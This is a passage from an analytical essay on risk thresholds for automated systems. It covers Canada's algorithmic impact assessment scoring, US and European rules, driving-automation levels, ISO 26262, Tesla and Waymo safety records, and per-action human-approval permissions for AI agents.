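The directive applies to software that makes, or helps an official make, an administrative decision, which is one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes software that only gives an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation, such as an estimate of the probability that a transaction is fraudulent. The benefits agency's software would be covered whether it suspended payments or only listed doubtful cases. The directive's scope is wider than that of the GDPR's rule, which applies to "solely" automated decisions.

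The guide excludes software that automates a calculation or applies a plain legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, because such software does not replace anyone's judgement. This reasonably spares departments from assessing every spreadsheet, but the excluded software can still do great damage. If a program adds up a claimant's income over the wrong twelve months, it will make the same mistake for everyone, and a department could argue that the directive never applied.

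The directive also covers only about 97 federal institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency, which pays child benefits as well as collecting tax, is exempt because of the law that created it. A Canadian version of HMRC's travel-data scheme could therefore fall outside the directive.

### The four impact levels

The table shows the main requirements in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

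| Level | Impact | Usual effects | Notice to the public | Expert review | Who makes the final decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | None | None | Software may | None |
| II | Moderate | Probably reversible, short-term | Plain-language notice | One expert | Software may | None |
| III | High | Hard to reverse, ongoing | Notice and published details of the system | One expert | A person | Head of the department |
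| IV | Very high | Irreversible, perpetual | Notice and published details of the system | Two experts | A person | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

At level II and above, a department that refused someone a benefit also had to explain the decision to that person. At level I, it only had to publish a general explanation of common results.

Before the 2025 update, the Secretariat proposed changes in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). Every level would require notice, and departments would have to make appeals "timely, effective, and easy to access". They would also have to record complaints and each time staff overrode a system, and use those records to correct faults. According to Button, the current rules require a deputy minister, the senior civil servant in a department, to authorise systems at level II as well as level III. Human intervention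 is still mandatory only from level III.

Few regulatory schemes give reversibility such a prominent place. But the level descriptions assume that more severe impacts also last longer and are harder to reverse, which often isn't true. Suppose software wrongly refuses a visitor's visa and an officer reverses the refusal two weeks later, after the visitor has missed their mother's funeral. The refusal was brief enough for level I, but missing the funeral is irreversible, which fits level IV. Travellers likewise couldn't recover the days they lost in 2022 when the border app ArriveCAN wrongly told them to quarantine.

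In practice the descriptions don't have to resolve such cases, because the level depends on the total score alone.

### How the score works

The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, in six areas.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
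| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |
| All areas | 65 | 169 | 100% |

A system that scores up to 25% of the 169 points is at level I. Level II covers scores up to 50%, level III up to 75% and level IV up to 100%.

The impact area includes the questions on rights, health, income and reversibility. A system with the maximum score in that area and no points elsewhere would have 52 points, or 31%, which the tool labels "moderate" impact. No real system would have such lopsided answers, but Level III starts at about 86 points, so any system that reaches it must get at least 34 points from outside the impact area.

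Reversibility has even less influence, because those 52 points are spread across 20 impact questions, an average of 2.6 points each. If "reversible" scored 1 and "irreversible" scored 4, the difference would be less than 2% of the total, while each level spans 25%. Even a question worth 10 points would account for only 6%.

The questionnaire adds only a few points for reversibility, which poorly reflects how reversibility affects harm. Slower correction multiplies the harm of a wrong decision. In the earlier example, it made the benefits agency's wrongful suspensions nearly five times as harmful.

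Two hypothetical systems show what can go wrong. One is a short, published rule that selects people for deportation using a single government record. The other is a complicated model that uses many sources of personal data to choose which families get free museum tickets.

| Area | Deportation rule | Museum tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 8 | 12 |
| System | 4 | 13 |
| Algorithm | 2 | 12 |
| Decision | 8 | 2 |
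| Impact | 46 | 9 |
| Data | 10 | 44 |
| Total | 78 (46%) | 92 (54%) |
| Level | II | III |

These scores require a person to make the final decision about the museum tickets but not about the deportations. The questionnaire allows this result, although immigration law would probably prevent it.

There is a case for giving data so much weight, because bad data are a common cause of wrong decisions, as the missing return journeys in HMRC's travel records showed, and personal data can leak. The World Privacy Forum (2024) explains that the Secretariat sets the points for each question by its relative importance, and that using personal data raises the score. So the data questions partly measure how likely an error is, and the impact questions measure how much harm it would do. Both matter, but when their points are added together, good data can offset the potential for terrible harm in the total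 score.

A simple fix would be for the Secretariat to keep the points but set a minimum of level III for any system whose errors could do serious harm that is hard to reverse. The harm must be serious as well as hard to reverse, because otherwise a permanent but trivial effect, such as a misspelt name in an old file, would trigger a full review. Departments might respond by ticking "likely reversible" more often, but they can already do that, and outsiders would at least know which answer to check if the minimum depended on one answer.

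### Unknown answers and deductions

Officials who do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. A department that has never looked into how its system affects disabled people can therefore get a lower score than one that looked and found a problem. A cautious scheme would score an unknown answer as the worst one until somebody had checked.

Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use. The rule is the same both times, but it is easier to defend the first time, when many answers are still unknown, than the second, when departments have much less excuse for not knowing them.

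The tool also has 41 questions, worth up to 77 points in total, about precautions such as consultation, data checks and a way to appeal. If a system earns at least 80% of those points (62 or more), the department deducts 15% from its risk score.

This can affect the answer to the benefits director's opening question. If the agency's software scores 96 points, or 57%, it is at level III, and a caseworker has to make the final decision on every suspension. If the agency then earns 62 points for its precautions, the score drops to 81.6, or 48%, which puts the software at level II and lets it stop payments by itself. Some of those precautions may well make wrongful suspensions rarer or easier to correct. Others, such as logging which version of the software made each decision, help investigators afterwards but not a family that can't pay its rent this month. The agency gets the lower score without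 having to show that wrongful suspensions have fallen.

Departments also score themselves. Button reports that the directive's own reviews have criticised this self-scoring, the lack of independent enforcement and the vague standard for a "meaningful explanation". The main check is that departments must publish their completed assessments online, so others can test a score against the system it describes.

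### The employment insurance model

One published assessment, Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, covers Employment Insurance, which pays people who have lost their jobs. When new information arrives about a claim, such as a corrected employment record, an officer may have to recalculate the benefit. About 300,000 of these tasks arise in a normal year, and more than 1.7 million arose during the pandemic.

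The department trained a model to reduce the backlog, concentrating on claims that had ended or gone dormant. For each claim, the model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the cases where the model predicts no change and give officers the rest.

The model scored 30 points, which put it at level I. An older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had a maximum of 126 points. On that scale, 30 points is 24%, just within the limit for level I. The points came from four areas.

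| Area | Points | Largest items |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for automation | 2 | Without the system, service would be slow or inefficient |
| Decision | 1 | It concerns social assistance |
| Impact | 9 | Partial automation scored 2, and seven other answers scored 1 each |
| Data | 18 | Personal data, several data sources and links to other IT systems scored 4 each |

The department answered that the effects were "reversible", which added 1 point to the score, while connecting the model to another computer system added 4. Questions about data added twice as many points as questions about impact. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for another Employment Insurance backlog system contains the same answers on reversibility and duration, even though that system makes decisions that a person would otherwise make.

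The department gave weak reasons for its answers. Where the form required an explanation of why the effects are reversible and brief, the department wrote about reducing the backlog and easing officers' workload. It pasted the same paragraph under the questions about rights and about equality, dignity and privacy. None of this explains how anyone would reverse a mistake. The department also answered that the model interfaces with other IT systems, then earned a point for precautions by stating that the information stays in a closed system with no connections to any other. The person filling in the form may have understood the two questions differently, but a reviewer should have asked. The directive required no expert review at level I.

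### What "90%" means

According to a written explanation in the assessment, the model is 90% accurate in identifying claims that need no change. This figure is ambiguous and has no effect on the score.

It might mean that 90% of the cases the model marks as "no change" need none. If the department closed 200,000 such cases, 20,000 of them should have led to a change. Some of those people would have been overpaid, and the mistake would benefit them. If half were underpaid, 10,000 people would lose money they were owed.

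Or it might mean that the model finds 90% of the cases that need no change. That figure wouldn't measure how many underpaid people the model wrongly puts in the same group, so a program that marked every case as needing no change would score 100%.

The department needs to know what share of underpaid claims the model closes. The assessment describes this error as the worst case, in which someone eligible for a higher benefit gets a prediction of no change. It does not include the error's frequency, and it rates the economic impact as "little to no".

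That is true for some claimants, because the difference would be a few dollars. For someone who has been out of work for months, a higher weekly rate over the whole claim could add up to a month's rent. The department presumably called the effects reversible because it can still pay the money if it discovers the mistake, but it can't correct a mistake that nobody notices.

### How an underpaid person would find out

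Under the rules the assessment cites, level I required no notice, so the department didn't have to tell claimants that it was using the model. Claimants would notice if their benefit stopped, but they see no change when the model wrongly closes a case, because their payment stays the same or their claim stays closed. The system also cannot give reasons for its predictions.

To catch mistakes, the department's staff review random samples of the cases with no expected change, and an officer will do the recalculation if the claimant inquires. Claimants can also formally challenge a decision. Inquiring is an easy way to get a recalculation, but claimants would have to know that new information had reached their file, that it might raise their benefit and that nobody had acted on it, and hardly any would know all of this.

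Suppose the department wrongly closes 10,000 underpaid claims. Staff recheck 2% of them and correct every error they find, and another 1% of the claimants happen to ask about theirs. The department would then correct about 300 errors, or 3%. By the calculation used for appeals against suspensions, that is too few to justify a lower threshold.

In 2024 the Secretariat proposed notice at every level. The notice would be a general statement, posted wherever people use the service, that an automated system makes or assists decisions. It would be of limited help because it would not tell a particular claimant that the department had closed the recalculation on their file. A short letter could do that, and could also list the employment dates and earnings on record for the claimant to check.

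Another remedy is to set the model's threshold by the cost of the worst error. If an officer's review costs $30 and the average underpaid claimant is owed $600, the department should close a case without review only when the model's estimated chance of an underpayment is below 5%. The department would first have to check these estimates against a sample of cases that officers had fully recalculated. The random spot checks could supply that sample.

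The department can fairly reply that the old arrangement was not very accurate. With a large enough backlog, an underpaid claimant could wait years for an officer to open the file. If the model moves most underpaid claims to the front of the queue, more people may get their money, and get it sooner, than before. That is a good argument for using the model, but the claimants it misses are still harmed, and the department still has reason to inform them, since a letter costs far less than an officer's time.

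### The American test

The United States uses one main test, where Canada uses 65 questions. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21. Under this memo, an AI system is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and provide human oversight. People harmed by the system should have access to human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

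Since this test depends on the effect of a decision, a department can't offset a serious effect with tidy data or a simple algorithm. The deportation rule would be high-impact if it counted as AI, but the museum tickets almost certainly would not be. The Canadian insurance model would probably be high-impact, because its prediction is the main reason for closing a claim, which may be worth hundreds of dollars.

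The test has only two outcomes, however, so software that helps decide who gets a small grant can face the same basic duties as software that helps decide who goes to prison. It also depends on the words "principal basis". An agency could argue that a fraud score is one of several things a caseworker considers, even if caseworkers follow the score nearly every time. Canada's directive avoids that argument by covering any software that contributes to a decision.

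An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system after deciding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The first ground is sensible. A veterans' hospital shouldn't have to switch off a working alarm system while it completes paperwork. The second is much looser, because an agency with a million unprocessed claims could say that almost any delay impedes its operations. The officer who grants the waiver works for the agency that wants it. The agency must report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget, but people whose claims the software rejects have no say in the decision.

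### Lists of systems that always or never need assessment

The European Law Institute's *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* offer a third design, intended for public authorities. They list some systems that always need an impact assessment and others that never do, so officials have to examine individually only the systems on neither list. The institute is an independent non-profit that recommends improvements to European law, so its rules are not binding unless a legislature adopts them.

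A list of systems that always need assessment avoids the arithmetic problem in Canada's tool. If software that suspends subsistence benefits is on the list, no combination of low scores can remove it. With a list of exempt systems, an office that wants to sort its incoming post by language doesn't have to answer dozens of questions to learn that the risk is small. Lists provide certainty, but legislators have to predict which systems will be dangerous. They may overlook one, as the EU's AI Act arguably did with software that freezes bank accounts.

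Exempting a system from the rules requires more caution than including it. If a harmless system is wrongly included, an agency spends some weeks on unnecessary work, but a dangerous system that is wrongly exempted can harm people for years before anyone examines it. The list of exemptions should therefore be short and describe what each system does very narrowly. An exemption for "sorting post", for example, could cover software that sends a letter headed "appeal" to the wrong department, causing the sender to miss the deadline.

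Even a perfect list would determine only whether an agency has to carry out an assessment, not how good the assessment has to be. Employment and Social Development Canada completed its questionnaire, which describes the people the model may leave underpaid, but the level I rules did not require the department to contact those people.

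## Driving automation: levels that say who drives, not how safe the car is

Canada's impact levels are meant to grade harm, but the far better-known levels of driving automation only describe how a car and a person share the driving. These levels run from 0 to 5 and come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard known as J3016. A system's level depends on the answers to three questions.

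| Level | Who steers and brakes? | Who watches the road? | Who takes over on failure? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | A car with emergency braking |
| 1 | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver | Cruise control that keeps its distance |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Cruise control that also steers |
| 3 | System | System | A person, when the car asks | A feature for motorway traffic jams |
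| 4 | System | System | System | A driverless taxi within one city |
| 5 | System | System | System | A car that can drive itself wherever a person could |

Levels 1 to 4 apply only in the conditions a feature is built for, such as certain roads or speeds. A passenger at level 4 can sleep, because the car must be able to bring itself to a safe stop.

A higher level of automation does not mean a higher risk. SAE International treats the level numbers as labels and rejects the idea that level 4 is "better" than level 3. Driverless shuttles have run at level 4 for decades on enclosed airport tracks, where almost nothing can get in their way. A level 2 car on a busy motorway can do much more harm than one of these shuttles.

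No level implies a crash rate. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what the feature is designed to do, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify it. Poor performance doesn't automatically change the level. If someone using a level 3 feature falls asleep, the feature is still level 3 and that person is still supposed to take over.

These choices are reasonable for a shared vocabulary, but they make the levels useless as deployment thresholds, because a law that allowed every level 4 car onto public roads would allow unsafe cars as well as safe ones.

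### Grading hazards with ISO 26262

Carmakers grade risk with a different standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), known as ISO 26262. It deals with faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers list the hazards that a fault could cause and rate each one on three scales. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* gives the range of each:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
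- Exposure runs from E0 ("incredible") to E4 (high probability). It measures how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, not how often the fault occurs.
- Controllability has four classes, C0 to C3, from "controllable in general" to "difficult to control or uncontrollable".

The three ratings together determine an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with the strictest requirements at D. The standard sets out the combinations in a table, but adding the three digits gives the same answer. A sum of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. If the sum is lower, or any rating is zero, ordinary quality management is enough.

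Suppose a fault makes a car brake as hard as it can at 120 km/h on a motorway. The car behind may run into it at high speed, so the severity is S3. Many people do more than a tenth of their driving on motorways, so the exposure is E4. The driver can't release the brakes and the driver behind has only a second or two to react, so the controllability is C3. The three numbers add up to 10, which puts the hazard at level D. The table compares this hazard with others, using illustrative ratings.

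| Hazard | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended full braking on a motorway | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |
| The same fault, with braking limited to a gentle slowing | 2 | 4 | 2 | B |
| Steering drifts slowly out of lane while the driver watches | 3 | 4 | 1 | B |
| The same drift with nobody watching | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |
| The speedometer always shows zero | 1 | 4 | 1 | None |

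*What Is Automotive Functional Safety?*, a guide from the parts supplier Aptiv, gives the speedometer example and notes that the driver would easily notice the fault and could drive more cautiously or call a tow truck. In the second row, the strictest requirements move to whatever limits the braking. This is usually worthwhile because a simple limiter is much easier to test than the software it restrains.

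Controllability is the closest equivalent in driving to reversibility. Nobody can undo a fatal crash, so a mistake can only be corrected between the fault and the collision. A driver may have two seconds to do this, whereas the benefits agency has days to correct a wrongful suspension. ISO 26262 puts a hazard in class C1 if at least 99% of drivers could avert the harm, C2 if at least 90% could, and C3 if fewer could.

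In the drifting car example, the same fault can rise from ASIL B to ASIL D when nobody is watching the road. The SAE level determines whether anyone is watching, so it can affect the risk class even though it is not one itself.

ISO 26262 has gaps as a threshold. At level D it sets a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours, but it has no such number for software. It also covers only faults, so it doesn't address a case where every sensor works and the software, running as designed, mistakes a white lorry for the sky. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers those mistakes.

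### The boundary between levels 2 and 3

A good level 2 car can steer, brake and change lanes for an hour without help, but the driver is still responsible for watching the road the whole time. At level 3, the driver may stop watching until the car signals them to take over.

Carmakers have a commercial reason to stay just below level 3, because they can sell nearly the same convenience while the driver remains responsible for supervising. Huang's *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model* (2026) describes an industry focusing on "Level 2+" systems that mimic level 3 performance. Carscoops' *Audi Gives Its Biggest SUV Level 2 Hands-Free Driving* (2026) notes that Audi had given up on level 3 years earlier. The "2+" label blurs who is supposed to do what, which is why SAE International rejects fractional levels.

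As driving software improves, drivers get less practice at noticing its mistakes, and people tend to trust a system that is usually right. Better software can therefore make the driver a worse safeguard. The car and driver together become safer only if the gain from the software is larger than the loss from weaker supervision, and the SAE level doesn't indicate whether it is.

Experiments have measured how long people need to take back control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 people ride in a simulated automated car at 70 mph. When prompted to take over without urgency, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A review of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues (2019), *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, found an average of about 2.7 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels 85 metres in 2.7 seconds and about 800 metres in 25.7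 seconds.

The slowest drivers would probably have hurried in an emergency. But a threshold based on the average response time would give many drivers too little time, and taking hold of the wheel is quicker than understanding what is happening on the road. United Nations rules for level 3 lane-keeping systems normally give the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts to stop itself. This seems sensible, since safety then doesn't depend entirely on the driver responding.

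These experiments make level 2 cars look better than they are, because the participants heard or saw a request to take over. A level 2 system that hasn't detected a stopped fire engine won't issue that request, so the driver has to notice both the fire engine and the system's failure to react to it.

### Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and speed control, is at level 2. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reviewed 956 crashes in an investigation of Autopilot that it closed in April 2024. It found that foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the crash, and in 19 of those for at least ten.

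Five seconds is nearly twice the average takeover time, so most attentive drivers should have had time to respond. NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add warnings and stricter checks on drivers' attention. Crashes continued, and NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

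Full Self-Driving, which also handles city streets, is a level 2 system too when used in customers' own cars. *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a Xinhua report carried by Sina, describes the investigation of 2.88 million cars that NHTSA opened in October 2025. The regulator had 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, cars entered a junction on a red light and hit other vehicles. A year earlier, NHTSA had opened another investigation after four crashes in poor visibility.

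Running a red light is a hard error for a supervising driver to catch. A driver who sees the car slow for a junction may reasonably expect it to stop, and has very little time to react if it then pulls away. Under ISO 26262, this would count as poor controllability, and telling the driver to pay attention does little to improve it.

*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths in November 2026. The federal records behind the report are partly redacted. A system can be engaged during a crash without having caused it, and nobody can calculate a crash rate from three crashes without knowing how far cars drove with the system on. Tesla can't use the same records to show that its system is safe, either.

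Courts have begun to reject the idea that the driver's duty to watch the road frees the carmaker from liability. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash that killed Naibel Benavides, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million. The jury put most of the blame on the driver, who had been using Autopilot and was reaching for a dropped phone.

In December 2025 a California administrative judge found that Tesla had misled customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". Tesla changed its marketing and avoided a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars in the state. SAE International advises against the term "self-driving" because people use it for anything from a car that helps with steering to one with no driver.

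Tesla's Cybercab avoids the ambiguity by having no steering wheel or pedals. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), commercial service began in Austin, Texas, on 3 September with a small number of cars. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified the car, including how far the company had relied on treating some federal safety standards as inapplicable. Whatever the inquiry finds, the passenger can't take over to prevent a crash, so the software needs to meet a much higher threshold than it would with a good supervisor.

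In October NHTSA also began considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three videos as evidence and reports no crashes. Three videos can't establish how often this happens, but a software fault could affect the whole fleet, so the allegation is worth investigating before a child is hurt.

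### The careful and competent driver

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car can be authorised as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without someone monitoring it, ready to step in immediately. Level 2 cars therefore don't qualify. The Act also allows the government to prosecute companies whose marketing could make people think an unauthorised car drives itself.

The government must write safety principles designed to make authorised cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer with these cars than without them. In 2025 it announced that it aimed to implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027.

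A careful and competent driver is a much higher standard than an average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If such driving made up 20% of all miles but caused 60% of injury crashes, the other 80% of miles would produce 40% of the crashes, so careful drivers would crash at half the average rate. A car that crashed 10% less often than average would still crash 80% more often than careful drivers.

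These shares are invented because nobody knows the real ones. Police record many drunk-driving crashes, but not how many miles drunk drivers cover without crashing. It is therefore harder to measure whether a car meets the British standard than to defend the standard. Regulators could test how a car handles staged emergencies and compare its performance with a model of an alert driver, but they would have to decide which emergencies matter.

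The Act also leaves open what a car should do when careful and competent people would disagree, for example about how long to wait behind a cyclist. It doesn't specify how much evidence a company needs.

### Waymo's crash record

The best crash evidence is about Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US car insurers, produced another, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026).

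| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Miles without a human driver | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Human baseline | Police records, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most and raised to allow for unreported injury crashes | Police records for the same urban areas, with no adjustment |
| All crashes worth reporting to police | – | 68% fewer |
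| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% fewer | – |

The first column implies about 183 injury crashes, compared with the 1,024 expected from the baseline, and three serious ones, compared with 58 expected. These differences are far too large to be due to chance.

Waymo reports minor scrapes that most drivers would never mention to the police, so Teoh and colleagues read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it. This left 64 Waymo crashes. The method involves judgement, but they counted the doubtful cases against Waymo.

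How much safer Waymo appears than human drivers depends heavily on the baseline. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. That is 90% below the human rate of 6.71 that Waymo uses for comparison, but only 47% below the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues found for the wider urban area. Some adjustment is fair because driving in the densest parts of the city is riskier, but a fivefold gap between baselines deserves more attention than it gets. Waymo does well against either, but anyone who quotes the percentage should also state the baseline.

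Small samples can also mislead. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 3% higher than human drivers', based on two crashes in just over half a million miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there, with 84% fewer injury crashes than its baseline.

The record has several other limits:

- Both comparisons leave out motorways, and the cities have almost no snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.
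- Almost half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. This can't explain everything, because Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off.
- Waymo's figures omit crashes in which its car was not touched, even if it may have contributed to them.
- The figures combine many versions of the software, so a recent change for the worse could be hard to see.

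The record also doesn't show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo has driven close to the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but that figure applies only to a record with no deaths. Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car hit an empty Waymo and other vehicles waiting at a traffic light. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven enough miles to compare fatal crash rates.

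The results also apply only to Waymo. Teoh and colleagues couldn't study other companies because no national rule requires operators to publish their mileage, and the others released little or none. A regulator that wanted a threshold based on performance would first have to require operators to publish their mileage.

Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human standard "way too low", and Teoh and colleagues caution that crashing less often than people do does not make a car "safe". But using the invented figures above, a car with 82% fewer injury crashes than average would have 64% fewer than careful drivers. Waymo would therefore probably meet the British standard on the streets it now serves, unless careless driving causes an even larger share of crashes than the example assumes.

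### The argument for early deployment

Some researchers think driverless cars are worth releasing once they are even slightly safer than the average human driver. In the RAND report *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared releasing them when they are 10% safer with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of the hundreds of possible futures they modeled, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades.

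A simplified version shows why. Suppose 40,000 people die on a country's roads each year, and driverless cars take over a tenth of the miles, which would otherwise account for 4,000 of those deaths. The cars start out 10% safer than human drivers and improve steadily to 90% safer after ten years on the road. They save 20,000 lives in those ten years and another 18,000 in the next five. If developers would need all 15 years to build an equally good car without road experience, waiting would lead to 38,000 more deaths.

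Most of this gain comes from the cars becoming safer over time. If they stayed 10% safer for the whole 15 years, they would save only 6,000 lives. The argument therefore depends on cars improving faster through use than developers could improve them with test drivers and simulations. It also depends on driverless miles replacing human ones. If cheap taxis put many more cars on the road, the extra driving could cancel out a 10% safety advantage.

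The same arithmetic would also justify deploying cars that are more dangerous than human drivers, which most people would not accept. If the cars began 10% more dangerous than people and improved to the same standard over the same ten years, they would still save 34,000 lives by the end. But about 200 extra people would die in the first year, many of whom had never agreed to take part. Anyone who rejects that trade-off thinks something matters besides the total number of lives saved, and the British requirement to match careful drivers is one way to write that into law.

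Public reaction is another problem for early release. Teoh and colleagues recall that two crashes, one involving Uber in 2018 and the other Cruise in 2023, were enough to shut down driverless programmes. In the example, a terrible crash after two years might lead to a ban until year 20, while a country that waited could introduce much better cars in year 15. Waiting would then save about 16,600 more lives. Early release would still be the better choice unless the chance of such a ban was above about 70%, though the example leaves out the harm that a ban in one country might do elsewhere.

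The most practical difficulty is showing that a car really is 10% safer. Deaths are too rare to show this, so a regulator would have to rely on injuries. At Waymo's baseline of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a car that was 10% safer would need to drive about 65 million miles to have just a 50% chance of proving that it was safer than human drivers. A car that was 80% safer could do so in about two million, so a low threshold is much harder to enforce than a high one.

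Supervised testing can supply some of those miles, but test drivers prevent crashes that the car would have had alone. A regulator could instead release the cars in stages, as Utah is doing with AI prescriptions. A staged release would save fewer lives than an immediate one if the cars are as good as their makers hope, but it would also cause fewer deaths if they aren't.

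## AI agents: permission for each action

An AI agent, unlike a car's software, may do several very different things within one task. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to organise the summer party. The agent reads the staff's diaries, emails four restaurants, pays a deposit and deletes last year's guest list to avoid confusion. A single tier for the whole agent would be too strict for reading the diaries or too lax for paying the deposit and deleting the list.

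*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) grades whole agents that companies build for their own use and sets stricter controls for more autonomous ones. Such a grade helps a company decide whether to install an agent, but, like the EU AI Act's classes, it doesn't determine whether the agent may delete a particular file.

### Sorting actions by effect

A company can instead set a permission for each action. An agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that do things like open a file or send a message, so the company can put a check between the agent and its tools. The check can allow an action, allow it and log it, hold it until a person approves, or block it.

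*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of action and a default permission for each. The examples below come from the summer party.

| Class | What someone can undo | Example | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing has changed | Reading a diary | Run freely |
| R1 | Everything, from a saved copy | Editing a private file after saving the old version | Run, then notify |
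| R2 | Enough, at a known cost | Booking a table with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or keep to an agreed budget |
| R3 | Perhaps, with outside help or unlimited effort | Changing who can log in to the booking system | Ask every time |
| R4 | The effects are permanent | Sending the guest list to a restaurant | Never without a person's authorisation |

An action belongs in R1 only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the agent or its user can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A log of changes may meet only the first condition.

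A database tool that looks up customer records can often delete them too, so one tool can belong in several classes, and the check has to examine the details of each request. Waghmare and Sufi put any request that the check doesn't recognise in R4, which will annoy users but is much safer than the opposite default.

They rated 536 tools and put 62% in R0 and 21% in R4. The ratings are debatable. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI suggestions, only 75 matched the original list and 67 were stricter. One disagreement was over whether an outsider might have noticed a change. A company should therefore check such a list against its own systems before relying on it.

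Waghmare and Sufi accept that their classes don't replace a judgement of severity. Switching off a hospital's booking system for a morning, for example, may be fully reversible and still do a lot of harm.

One way to take both reversibility and severity into account is to compare what an approval saves with what it costs. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, c the share of wrong actions that the approver catches, and L the loss that remains after any correction. Approval is worthwhile if

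p × c × L > the cost of asking

Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are wrong, the approver catches 60% of those, and each request for approval takes a dollar's worth of time. The agent should then ask when a mistake would cost more than about $167. Asking before a $5,000 payment that can't be recovered prevents an average loss of $30, while asking before a file edit that would cost $5 to fix prevents an average loss of three cents.

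### Autonomy levels and Singapore's framework

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, graded agents by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What happens with the party |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The manager plans it, and the agent drafts an email when asked |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the manager can take over any of it |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks whether people would prefer a boat trip |
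| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or before a step such as paying the deposit |
| 5 | Observer | The manager can read the log or switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from how capable an agent is. A company worried about errors can make a very capable agent ask for permission before every step, and doesn't have to choose a weaker model.

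Like the levels of driving automation, these levels describe who does what, not how much harm an error would do. An agent that sorts holiday photos and one that manages a pension could both be at level 4. Feng and colleagues suggest that level 1 suits high-stakes expert work and level 4 large numbers of minor decisions, but an agent's level doesn't depend on the stakes.

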